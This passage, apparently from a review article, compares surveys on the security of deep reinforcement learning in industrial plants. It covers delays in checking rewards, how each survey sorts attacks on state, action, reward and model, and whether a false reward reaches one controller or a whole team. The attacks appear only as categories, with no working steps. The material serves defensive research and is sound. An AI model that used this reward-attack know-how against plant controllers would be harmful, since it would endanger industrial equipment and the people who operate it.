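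A slow check is less of a problem for rewards than for control commands, because a valve may need a command within a second but the learner can wait for a reward. If a pump receives one reward per minute and a check takes 21 seconds, the check can keep up, and learning is only slightly delayed. Engineers can also run the check on a server instead of the small computer beside the machine, if the readings reach the server intact.

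### How a survey of reinforcement learning treats rewards

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the learning method rather than the industry. It surveys representative work from 2021 to 2025 and classifies attacks by whether they alter the state, the action, the reward or the model. Reward attacks are one of its four main categories, whereas the industrial review mentions a controller's reward mainly when describing one study that estimates it.

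The difference comes largely from how each review sorts its material. Alsaidlani and colleagues group most attacks by the technique that produces the false data, so an attack on a reward could fall under poisoning, false sensor data or reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues use four categories that make reward attacks easy to find but do not show whether an attacker could carry one out in a plant. That depends on the physical limits and access that the industrial review emphasises.

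A 2020 survey by Ilahi and colleagues classified attacks on deep reinforcement learning by four targets. Wu and colleagues later used the same four targets, but say they knew of no earlier comprehensive review of attacks and adversarial training in the field. The newer survey's formal model has one agent and one reward function, and its categories do not distinguish a false reward that reaches one agent from one that reaches a whole team. In a plant with several learning controllers, that distinction determines which machines change their behaviour and which records engineers have to check.
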